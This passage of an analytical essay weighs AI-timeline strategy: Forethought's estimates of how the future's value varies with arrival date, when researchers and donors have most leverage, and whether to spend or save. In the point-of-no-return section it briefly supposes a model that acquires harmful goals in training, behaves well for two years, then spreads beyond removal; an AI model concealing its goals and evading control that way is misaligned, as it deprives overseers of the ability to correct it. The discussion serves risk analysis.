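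### How much weight the estimates can bear

Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the third and fourth rows, which are the hardest to estimate. If the probabilities in those two rows were the same for 2027 and 2035, the advantage would fall from 29% to about 4% in Taylor's estimates and from 54% to about 6% in MacAskill's. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the fourth.

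Taylor also seems to have made an arithmetic slip, since the four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With the higher figure, the future is worth about 75% more in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, instead of 93% more. The ranking of the dates stays the same.

The assumptions about China deserve more doubt. Forethought has reasons to expect China to gain ground, such as its ability to expand industrial production quickly, which would matter more if a later intelligence explosion depended on making chips. But the estimates require guesses about who will lead in 2045 and how that government will use its power. MacAskill also mentions an opposing argument, that if AI produces ideas that corrupt people's values, a state that controls information might protect its citizens better than an open society.

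Taylor and MacAskill first expected the future to be better on long timelines, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic, but they changed their minds after thinking about China. They say that using a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on a different day, could easily lead them to rank the earliest date first. They care more about the method, which considers the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk, than about the ranking.

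The method is more reliable than the numbers. If v could plausibly be 30% higher or lower in 2027 than in 2035, v gives little reason to prefer either date, and the choice depends mostly on how much a particular person can reduce the risk in each case.

### Why researchers and funders get different answers

Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately meet the 29% or 54% threshold. If AI arrives early, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and these researchers and policymakers are already in place.

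The S-shaped model, in which a unit of effort adds α × p(1 − p) to the chance of success, gives a rough test of whether the threshold is realistic. Suppose takeover risk is 10% in the 2035 case and α, the effectiveness of effort, is the same for both dates. Work aimed at 2027 passes Taylor's threshold if the 2027 risk is above about 13%, and MacAskill's if it is above about 17%, unless takeover is nearly certain. Anyone who thinks an early arrival is much more dangerous, but not hopeless, would favour work aimed at 2027.

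The result is very different if a lack of time makes effort half as effective, halving α in 2027. By Taylor's figures, the risk must then be at least 37% for an early arrival to give present actors more leverage, and by MacAskill's, no level of risk is high enough. A shorter deadline may barely reduce the effectiveness of a researcher who has a finished method and a job at an AI company, but someone who still needs training loses nearly all of theirs.

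Money takes longer to put to use than existing skills. Forethought doubts that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, and suggests that funders concentrate on dates closer to 2035. A slower transition might also give funders a long period when they can pay AIs to do research. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for any number of equally skilled copies without finding and training each worker.

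Funders who invest in today's leading AI companies therefore gain most if AI arrives early, when the profits are hardest to spend. If it arrives later, they have more time to spend the money, but by then another company may have taken the lead or a market fall may have wiped out much of the gain.

For people trying to improve how well the future goes if there is no AI takeover, Forethought tentatively advises planning for transformative AI to arrive around 2045, mainly because takeover is less likely in that case and so their work is more likely to matter. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% with arrival in 2027 and 90% with arrival in 2045, the same improvement is worth 50% more in the 2045 case.

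As long as the chance of avoiding takeover in 2027 is at least 50%, this advantage can at most double the value of the same improvement at a later date. Differences in influence have no such limit. A person who knows the leaders of an AI company today might have ten times as much influence on a model built in 2027 as on one built by a foreign government in 2045. Forethought expects today's companies to be more receptive to unusual concerns, such as whether digital minds can suffer. It is unsure whether people could improve the future more on short or long timelines, so its advice to this group is the weakest of the three.

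The best projects also depend on when transformative AI arrives. Outreach to school and university students, support for candidates in junior political offices and a strong AI safety community in China would take years to produce results. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon.

### What changes when an early arrival looks likely

Forecasts have since moved towards the earliest scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now consider it likely unless a deliberate slowdown prevents it.

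A forecast like this changes which strategy is best, though not how much a strategy would achieve on each timeline. If automation by 2027 is twice as likely as automation around 2035, then to be as valuable as work aimed at 2035, work aimed at 2027 needs to reduce takeover risk only 64% as much by Taylor's figures, or 77% as much by MacAskill's.

The forecast can also lower a person's overall leverage. Suppose a researcher could spend the next year either testing AI models or setting up a training programme. The testing would cut takeover risk by 0.2 percentage points if AI research becomes automated in 2027, and the programme would cut it by 0.3 points if that happens in 2035. Neither would have any effect in the other case. With Taylor's values for v, and assuming that one of the two dates is correct, the expected benefits, in percentage points of the value of the best achievable future,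 are as follows.

| Probability of automation by 2027 | Testing models | Training programme |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| 66% | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 80% | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| 100% | 0.042 | 0 |

If the probability of an early arrival rises from 20% to 80%, the researcher should switch from the programme to testing. But testing is then worth only 0.034, about half the 0.065 that the programme was worth before. Good evidence that AI is near has therefore made the era more eventful while reducing this researcher's leverage. The same evidence would more than double the leverage of someone whose testing could cut the risk by a full point.

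The invented example leaves out any benefit from testing if AI arrives late. Forethought notes that direct work for an early arrival also builds up a group of researchers who can move on to other problems. If the testing also cut the risk by 0.1 points in the 2035 case, it would become the better choice once the probability of a 2027 arrival passed about 56%, instead of 66%. Long-term projects are less likely to help in both cases, because a training programme that produces its first graduates in 2029 cannot reduce the risk if AI arrives in 2027.

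The time left has also shrunk. Forethought's earliest scenario was up to two years away when the note appeared and at most thirteen months away by December 2026. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence may arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. On that timeline, if the leading company fails to align its AI, avoiding catastrophe would often require a pause or a strong slowdown within 6–12 months.

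Jurkovic believes that most people doing non-technical work in AI safety are pursuing plans that will take longer than that. He would have them try to persuade the companies or California's state government to slow development. He would turn to the federal government if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in gave it a reason to act. Outside technical experts could measure companies' progress and investigate misaligned behaviour, which would provide evidence for a pause and a way to check compliance with it.

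This advice follows if the forecast is right and such campaigns can succeed in time. The second condition needs its own evidence, because a short deadline rules out slow plans without making fast ones more likely to work. If a campaign in California has a 1% chance of success and would cut takeover risk by ten percentage points, it reduces the risk by an expected 0.1 percentage points, and that reduction must be divided among everyone who works on the campaign.

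The problem is also less neglected than it was in January 2026, as the employees' statement on pacing and the US government's action against Anthropic's models show. More attention leaves less for each newcomer to add, though it may make a slowdown easier. Someone who already has access to the decision-makers could gain leverage from this while an outside donor loses it.

An early arrival also keeps powerful AI under American control less reliably than Taylor's figures assume. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from American to Chinese dominance in Taylor's 2027 calculation lowers the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power only from 76% to about 74%. Theft therefore changes the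 estimate little, unless it also makes war or a hasty race more likely.

People are trying to change when transformative AI arrives, whereas Forethought treats each date as given. Taylor's figures could be read as measuring the benefit of delay. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in either case, delaying arrival from 2027 to 2035 would raise the value of the whole future from 0.147 to 0.189.

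But the figures describe a future in which AI happens to arrive in 2035, partly because better AI proved hard to develop. That difficulty is one reason to expect slower change after automation. A treaty that postponed AI until 2035 would not make the research harder, and companies might keep building up computing power in the meantime, so progress could be very fast once the treaty ended. But countries that had kept such a treaty for eight years would have shown that they could cooperate and would have had time to prepare. Anyone deciding whether to work for a delay needs an estimate of the future with a treaty, which could be better or worse than the one Taylor and MacAskill had in mind.

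## Whether influence peaks now, just before the transition or just after it

A donor who expects transformative AI soon, and who thinks people can affect how it goes, still has to decide when to act. The best time may already have passed. It could also be this year, or the last months before companies build the decisive systems, or some time after the transition, when the people in charge may understand far more.

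### Which times to compare

The hinge of history claim compares the present with every other time, past and future. Commenting on MacAskill's 2019 essay, Gregory Lewis objected that donors only need to compare how much good they can do now with how much they could do at the times their savings could reach. Nobody can send money to the past, and money saved today will almost certainly not reach anyone a million years from now. MacAskill credits Lewis with the point and suggests that the relevant period might be the next thousand years or so.

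He still wants to keep the wider comparison. On Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view, the arrival of superintelligence is the most important event of all time, not just of this millennium. Anyone who can't believe that has a reason to doubt their account of AI as well, and might act differently as a result. The past can also show what influential times look like. If the founding of the world religions was an influential time, the birth of a new ideology might be one too. A fund that somehow lasted longer than a thousand years could end up owning a large share of the world, so even a very small chance of that might matter a lot.

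*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* criticizes MacAskill's chapter for giving no probability for either version of the claim, so readers can't tell how much more likely he finds the narrower one.

For someone deciding what to do before 2029, Lewis's comparison is more useful, but there is no sharp line between times that savings can reach and times they can't. In the 2019 discussion, MacAskill thought a small fund's yearly chance of being lost was below 2%. Another participant worried more about people abandoning the fund's purpose, and cited very limited data in which two groups of people drifted from their values at rates of 11% and 18% a year.

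If $1,000 earns a 5% return and has a 2% yearly risk of being diverted from its purpose, its expected value for that purpose after a century is about $17,000. If the yearly risk is 11%, the expected value is about $1. The difference is much smaller over three years, when the money has a 94% chance of keeping its purpose at the lower risk and a 70% chance at the higher one. This kind of drift is therefore a serious objection to saving until 2126 but a modest one to saving until 2029.

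If money stops mattering after the transition, as Dickens assumes, expecting AI soon also shortens the period in which a donor can have influence, from a thousand years to a few.

### Does influence grow with knowledge?

MacAskill has a second argument against the hinge claim, which doesn't depend on how many people will ever live:

1. The influence of comparable people has grown over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have improved.
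2. Knowledge and opportunities will probably keep improving.
3. So the people who could receive our savings will probably have more influence than we do.

MacAskill asks whether we would want a well-educated European in 1600 to spend money on the long-run future or pass it on to us. That person might have believed that witches could summon storms, that mice grew out of piles of straw, and that a murdered body would bleed if the murderer came near. Someone in 1970 is a closer comparison, but scientists worked out the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Philosophers began to study population ethics seriously only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* came out in 1984, and MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone would reliably have put preventing extinction ahead of other good causes without that work.

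People today still don't know how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or whether civilisation would recover from a smaller one. They can't make good forecasts more than a few years ahead, and they have no good theory of how to treat a tiny probability of an enormous gain. MacAskill adds that if they are badly enough mistaken about morality, even their best-intended efforts could be doing harm.

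As a check, he considers people who only want to help others alive at the same time. He thinks that for them, too, a given amount of money does more good now than it ever did before, even though one might expect helping to get harder as the world gets richer. The cheap medicines that can now save the lives of the world's poorest people didn't exist in the 1920s.

Mogensen doubts that there is a trend to extend. MacAskill compares the present with 1600, 1920 and 1970, but says little about whether people in 1920 had more influence than people in 1600. Suppose influence was 1 in each of those years and is 10 today. Influence would be higher now than in any of the three years, but a single jump would explain that, and we couldn't infer that influence will rise further. The trend argument also implies that we have more influence than anyone before us, which is itself improbable by MacAskill's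 own argument about random picks.

Mogensen also finds it odd to conclude that we have more influence than people in the past, because causes come before their effects and those people shaped our opportunities, abilities and goals. His answer is that MacAskill's definition counts most of what they did for us as investment, and so leaves it out of their influence.

Earlier history gives the trend some support. One participant in the 2019 discussion pointed out that Lucretius, in ancient Rome, thought his age seemed inventive only because the world was young. Isaac Newton apparently argued something similar about the inventions of his day. Both were wrong to think nothing unusual was happening, and if progress keeps accelerating, people in every age could make the same mistake. MacAskill replied that if each generation has more influence than the last, that is a reason to save resources for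 later. But Lucretius and Newton were writing about invention, and a single person can still have less leverage in a more inventive age.

Mogensen's criticism weakens the extrapolation more than the mechanism behind it. If people in 2029 will know more about which projects work, a dollar will do more good if they spend it, whatever happened between 1600 and 1920. But better knowledge is useful only while there is still something to decide, which complicates the case for waiting if one expects AI soon. In MacAskill's own example, a person with a 60% chance of making the right decision should pass resources to a later person with an 80% chance. If the matter may already be settled by then, the later person's chance of making the right decision is 0.8 multiplied by the probability that it is still open. Passing the resources on is better only if that probability is above 75%.

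MacAskill expects the growth of knowledge to slow eventually, and thinks people might then want to spend much of their savings at especially pivotal moments. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, donors will face the deadline for influencing the transition long before they have learned most of what there is to learn.

### Whether the best chances have passed

One reader of Karnofsky's essays on the most important century suggested that the best opportunities to influence transformative AI may have come earlier, such as when the West became dominant, during the two world wars or during the Cold War. Karnofsky replied that actions in those periods did affect the future, but more chaotically and unpredictably than actions taken closer to the transition. This is a good answer about 1914 but a weaker one about the last few decades. Shulman's case for 1960 was that people could already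 have seen which fields needed founding.

People sometimes know that they are present at the beginning of something. John Adams, the second American president, wrote that the new country's institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and thought that if they started wrong, only an accident could set them right. MacAskill mentioned some of the founders as a possible exception to his rule that people at influential times knew too little to use their position.

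Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) describes one general reason to do such work later, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. A researcher who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may later find that another risk was worse, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

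Against this, he sets several kinds of work that are worth more if people do them early:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more wasted effort.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree, or a better-run organisation, pays off for longer if it comes first.
- **Growth.** An hour spent bringing people into a movement might lead to a hundred extra hours of work later on.
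- **Serial depth.** Builders can't start the tenth floor before the ninth. Research that has to go through many stages in order may need an early start too, though Ord is least certain of this one.

He guessed that research on particular risks in 2014 might well have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and doing more of the research on particular risks in the decades after that.

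The advice depended on having a lot of time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading AI researchers in the survey said 2050. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one hour of recruiting in 2014 becomes about 114 hours by 2040, close to Ord's hundredfold figure. Over three years at the same rate, it becomes only 1.7 hours. If transformative AI arrives before 2030, most of the case for putting growth first disappears. So does much of the case against specific research, because the danger is now close enough to examine.

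Course setting keeps more of its value as the deadline approaches. Correcting a mistake 26 years before the deadline, in a field that spends $10 million a year, redirects $260 million. With three years left and spending at $500 million a year, a correction redirects $1.5 billion, though it has less time to matter. Large fields are also harder to redirect, so this advantage belongs mainly to people the large funders will listen to.

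A past peak in leverage doesn't tell a donor whether to give now or wait. Leverage may have been higher in 1960 or 2014 than it is today, but it could be lower still by 2029, or it could be about to rise again. A commenter on MacAskill's essay drew several such curves to make this point. Even if leverage is falling faster than savings grow, a donor might do best to wait, provided leverage will recover and the savings can last until then.

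### The last years before the transition

One reason to expect influence to rise late is what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing which work will help when a risk is still far off. In 2014 nobody could run a safety test on a system resembling those that might transform the world. By 2026 METR's reviewers could work inside one of the companies building them. Researchers can now look for a specific fault in a model, see whether a repair works, and drop a bad idea within weeks.

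Decision-makers are also more willing to listen now. In 2014, an expert who proposed limits on AI training to a government would have had trouble getting a meeting. But news about AI reaches everyone at once, so anyone with a proposal now competes with many other people for the attention of ministers and company executives.

The third change is in the price of research. If the cost of having AI carry out a given piece of safety research halves every year, a dollar kept for three years will buy eight times as much research, before interest. The case for saving is weaker than this suggests, because the companies developing more powerful AI can buy the same cheap labour. If both kinds of research become eight times as fast, safety researchers will get more done each month but have fewer months to work. Waiting for cheaper labour is most useful for problems that take a fixed amount of work, such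 as checking a finished model for hidden faults.

People who want to spend in the last years before the transition also have to recognise those years when they come. One participant in the 2019 discussion doubted that they ever could, since history may not contain enough evidence to show which moments are decisive. In that case, the same participant suggested, it is sensible to save in ordinary times and spend heavily whenever there is even weak evidence that a crucial moment has come.

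Suppose that decisive decades are normally very rare, but current evidence suggests a 1% chance that this decade is the decisive one. If the chance is only 0.01% in each of the next 99 decades, this decade accounts for about half of the total chance over a thousand years. If returns are logarithmic, it should therefore get about half the money, even though there is a 99% chance that it is not the decisive decade. MacAskill thought this combination of probabilities unrealistic, because someone who gives this decade a 1% chance could hardly be confident that the chance will be far lower in each of the next 99.

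His reply is convincing if the signs are vague, because vague signs will keep appearing. The signs of imminent transformative AI are more specific, since they concern a particular technology and a particular set of companies. If AI does transform the world in the next few years, that first transition won't happen again later. If the forecasts are wrong, however, donors will see similar signs in the future, and those who have already spent everything will have no money left to act on them.

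### The point of no return

A donor who waits for the last moment also has to know when that is. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do so, rather than the day AI takes over. That point may come well before anyone can see a takeover.

The point of no return could come before the visible event in several ways. A model could acquire harmful goals in training, behave well for two years, and spread through so many companies and government offices that nobody could remove it. Thieves might copy a dangerous model, after which its developer could no longer recall it. The point of no return might not involve an AI with plans of its own, if a few officials gain control of automated police and armed forces and wait for a convenient moment to use them.

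The point of no return also comes at different times for different people. Suppose the training run that decides the outcome begins in January 2029. An existing team that needs three months to finish a safety test can start as late as October 2028. A donor who needs two years to found an organisation has to start by January 2027. Someone who needs a four-year training programme before they can help had to start by January 2025.

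The best time to act can therefore come before people understand the decision best. In the invented example below, people learn more each year about which decision is right, but the chance that the outcome is still undecided falls.

| Years from now | Chance of deciding correctly | Chance that the outcome is still open | Expected good from one unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | 0.60 |
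| 1 | 70% | 95% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 85% | 50% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | 0.18 |

The resources do the most good if used after one year. A donor who expects a visible takeover no earlier than the fifth year, and assumes that the outcome will stay open until then, would wait four years for the 90% chance of deciding correctly. Waiting that long would do less than a third as much good as acting at once.

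The example also shows why waiting a little can be right even with a deadline approaching. In the example, better knowledge adds more between now and next year than the risk of closure takes away. In reality, which effect is larger depends on figures that nobody has measured. The knowledge column has some evidence behind it, since people can look back and see how much their views on AI safety have changed in a year. The openness column is mostly guesswork, because people may pass a point of no return without noticing.

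For the same reason, it would be a mistake to give up because we suspect it is already too late to do anything. A 50% chance that it is too late would halve the expected good of every project but leave their ranking unchanged, unless some of them would still help in the worse case.

### Leaving decisions until afterwards

Perhaps the transition will lock in very little at once, and people in the following decades will still have a great deal to decide. In that case, it would not be the deadline we have treated it as so far.

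If so, they may be much better placed to decide it. MacAskill expects later people to be far better informed than even the most brilliant people alive now, and probably cleverer, with the help of AI and perhaps mind-enhancing technologies. They will also have had longer to think about ethics. He quotes Parfit's remark that non-religious ethics "is at a very early stage", and notes that this fits badly with Parfit's belief that we live at the hinge of history. If moral thinking has only just begun, later people will probably use resources better than we can.

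The transition may also be one of several. The reader who suggested that the best opportunities lay in the past also asked how many more revolutions as large as the industrial one might happen before civilisation settles into a stable form. If there are ten, the most influential time could easily be during one of the others. Another participant replied that AI may speed up change so much that a large share of those revolutions would also happen this century. In that case, the time after the transition might begin within a few years, and savings would not have to last long to reach it.

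Whether to leave decisions to later generations depends partly on what one thinks morality is. In his 2019 essay, MacAskill imagined Victorians deciding whether to act on their own values or pass their money on to us. If there are moral truths to discover, the Victorians should have trusted us, because we have had longer to look for them. If values are just what a person happens to care about, they had good reason to act themselves, or to leave money to a foundation bound to Victorian values, because we would spend their money on things they disliked.

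Leaving decisions to an AI makes this problem more acute. The AI's advice will depend on what its developers trained it to value, so anyone who plans to follow that advice is also trusting them. That might be wise if they have trained the AI to reason carefully and to explain its conclusions to people who disagree. But people have to make sure of this themselves before the AI starts giving advice.

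MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people cannot always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems. One difficulty is that a challenge may arrive before the AI needed to meet it. For example, an AI that can help design a biological weapon may arrive a year before one that people would trust to run the defence against it, and people would have to manage without the second system until then.

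Some agreements are also easier to reach early. Two countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI both have a reason to accept a rule that protects whichever falls behind, but once one is clearly ahead, it has less reason to agree. Early claims can also be cheap. In 1803 the United States paid $15 million, around $250 million in today's money, for the Louisiana territory, which makes up almost a quarter of the country. If companies or governments can make similar claims in space, the first claims may settle who owns a great deal before anyone knows what it is worth.

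Other decisions, such as what to do with another galaxy, can wait beyond this decade, since even light takes millions of years to travel between galaxies. The only urgent matter is to prevent any person or machine from gaining the power to decide for everyone. People who want to leave the large questions to their successors have a strong reason to do some direct work now, because their successors can choose only if those questions are still open.

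Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that people after the transition will have $100 billion to spend on the long-run future, that each dollar will do three times as much good as a dollar today, and that there is a 50% chance that they will be free to spend it. Saving $10 million for them would then do as much expected good as spending $15 million today. If the same $10 million instead raised that chance by 0.01 percentage points, it would do as much good as $30 million today, because the other $100 billion would be more likely to be of use. Saving does more good only if the best available project would raise the chance by less than 0.005 percentage points.

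This strongly favours direct work, as long as such projects exist. But a donor would find it very hard to show that a given $10 million had made a difference of even a hundredth of a percentage point.

### What three years of saving would have to achieve

The dispute between MacAskill and Manifund is about a shorter period. Suppose a donor could give $1 million now or keep it for three years:

1. At a return of 10% a year, the money grows 1.33-fold.
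2. If there is an 80% chance that the donor can still put it to use, the expected amount falls to 1.06 times the original.
3. If spending in the field has tripled by then, and returns are logarithmic, each dollar does a third as much good as it otherwise would. That leaves 0.35.

For waiting to break even, opportunities in three years must be about 2.8 times as good as today's, measured by what a dollar could do if the field were still its present size (*h* in Trammell's model). This figure changes a great deal with the assumptions.

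| Change to the example | How much better later opportunities must be |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 times |
| Investments return 30% a year | 1.7 times |
| Returns diminish more slowly (η = 0.5) | 1.6 times |
| Only a 50% chance that the money is still usable | 4.5 times |
| Spending in the field grows tenfold | 9.4 times |
| Spending in the field doesn't grow | 0.94 times |

The choice between spending now and saving depends mostly on how crowded the field becomes. If the field stays the same size, saving is slightly better even if opportunities don't improve. If the field's spending triples and opportunities don't improve, an investment would have to return about 55% a year for saving to be as good. AI companies' shares might return that much for a while, but as Carol N points out, other donors hold them too, so the field's spending may then more than triple.

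Raising the chance of deciding correctly from 60% to 80% improves opportunities only 1.33-fold, less than half the 2.8-fold improvement the donor needs. If AI labour made each dollar buy eight times as much useful research, that alone would be more than enough. Saving is therefore easier to defend for money that will buy research done by AI systems than for money meant to persuade officials, train students or found organisations.

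The 80% in the example is also hard to apply to donors who invest in AI, because their shares are likely to do best if AI advances very fast, which is also when money is most likely to become useless. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fast transition, in which the shares triple but the donor can no longer use the money. In the other 80% of cases, the shares grow by only 10% over the three years and the money remains usable. The expected usable amount is then 0.8 × 1.1, or 0.88 times the original, because the donor can spend the money only in the slower case. Multiplying the average growth of 1.48-fold by 80% would instead give 1.18, which would wrongly suggest that saving beats spending before accounting for crowding.

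Even so, some opportunities are worth saving for. If an AI company suddenly agrees to admit outside evaluators, or two governments need a way to verify a treaty within a month, a donor with savings can fund the work before other donors' boards have met. Hardly anyone else will be competing to fund such a project, so the threshold is closer to 0.94 than to 2.8.
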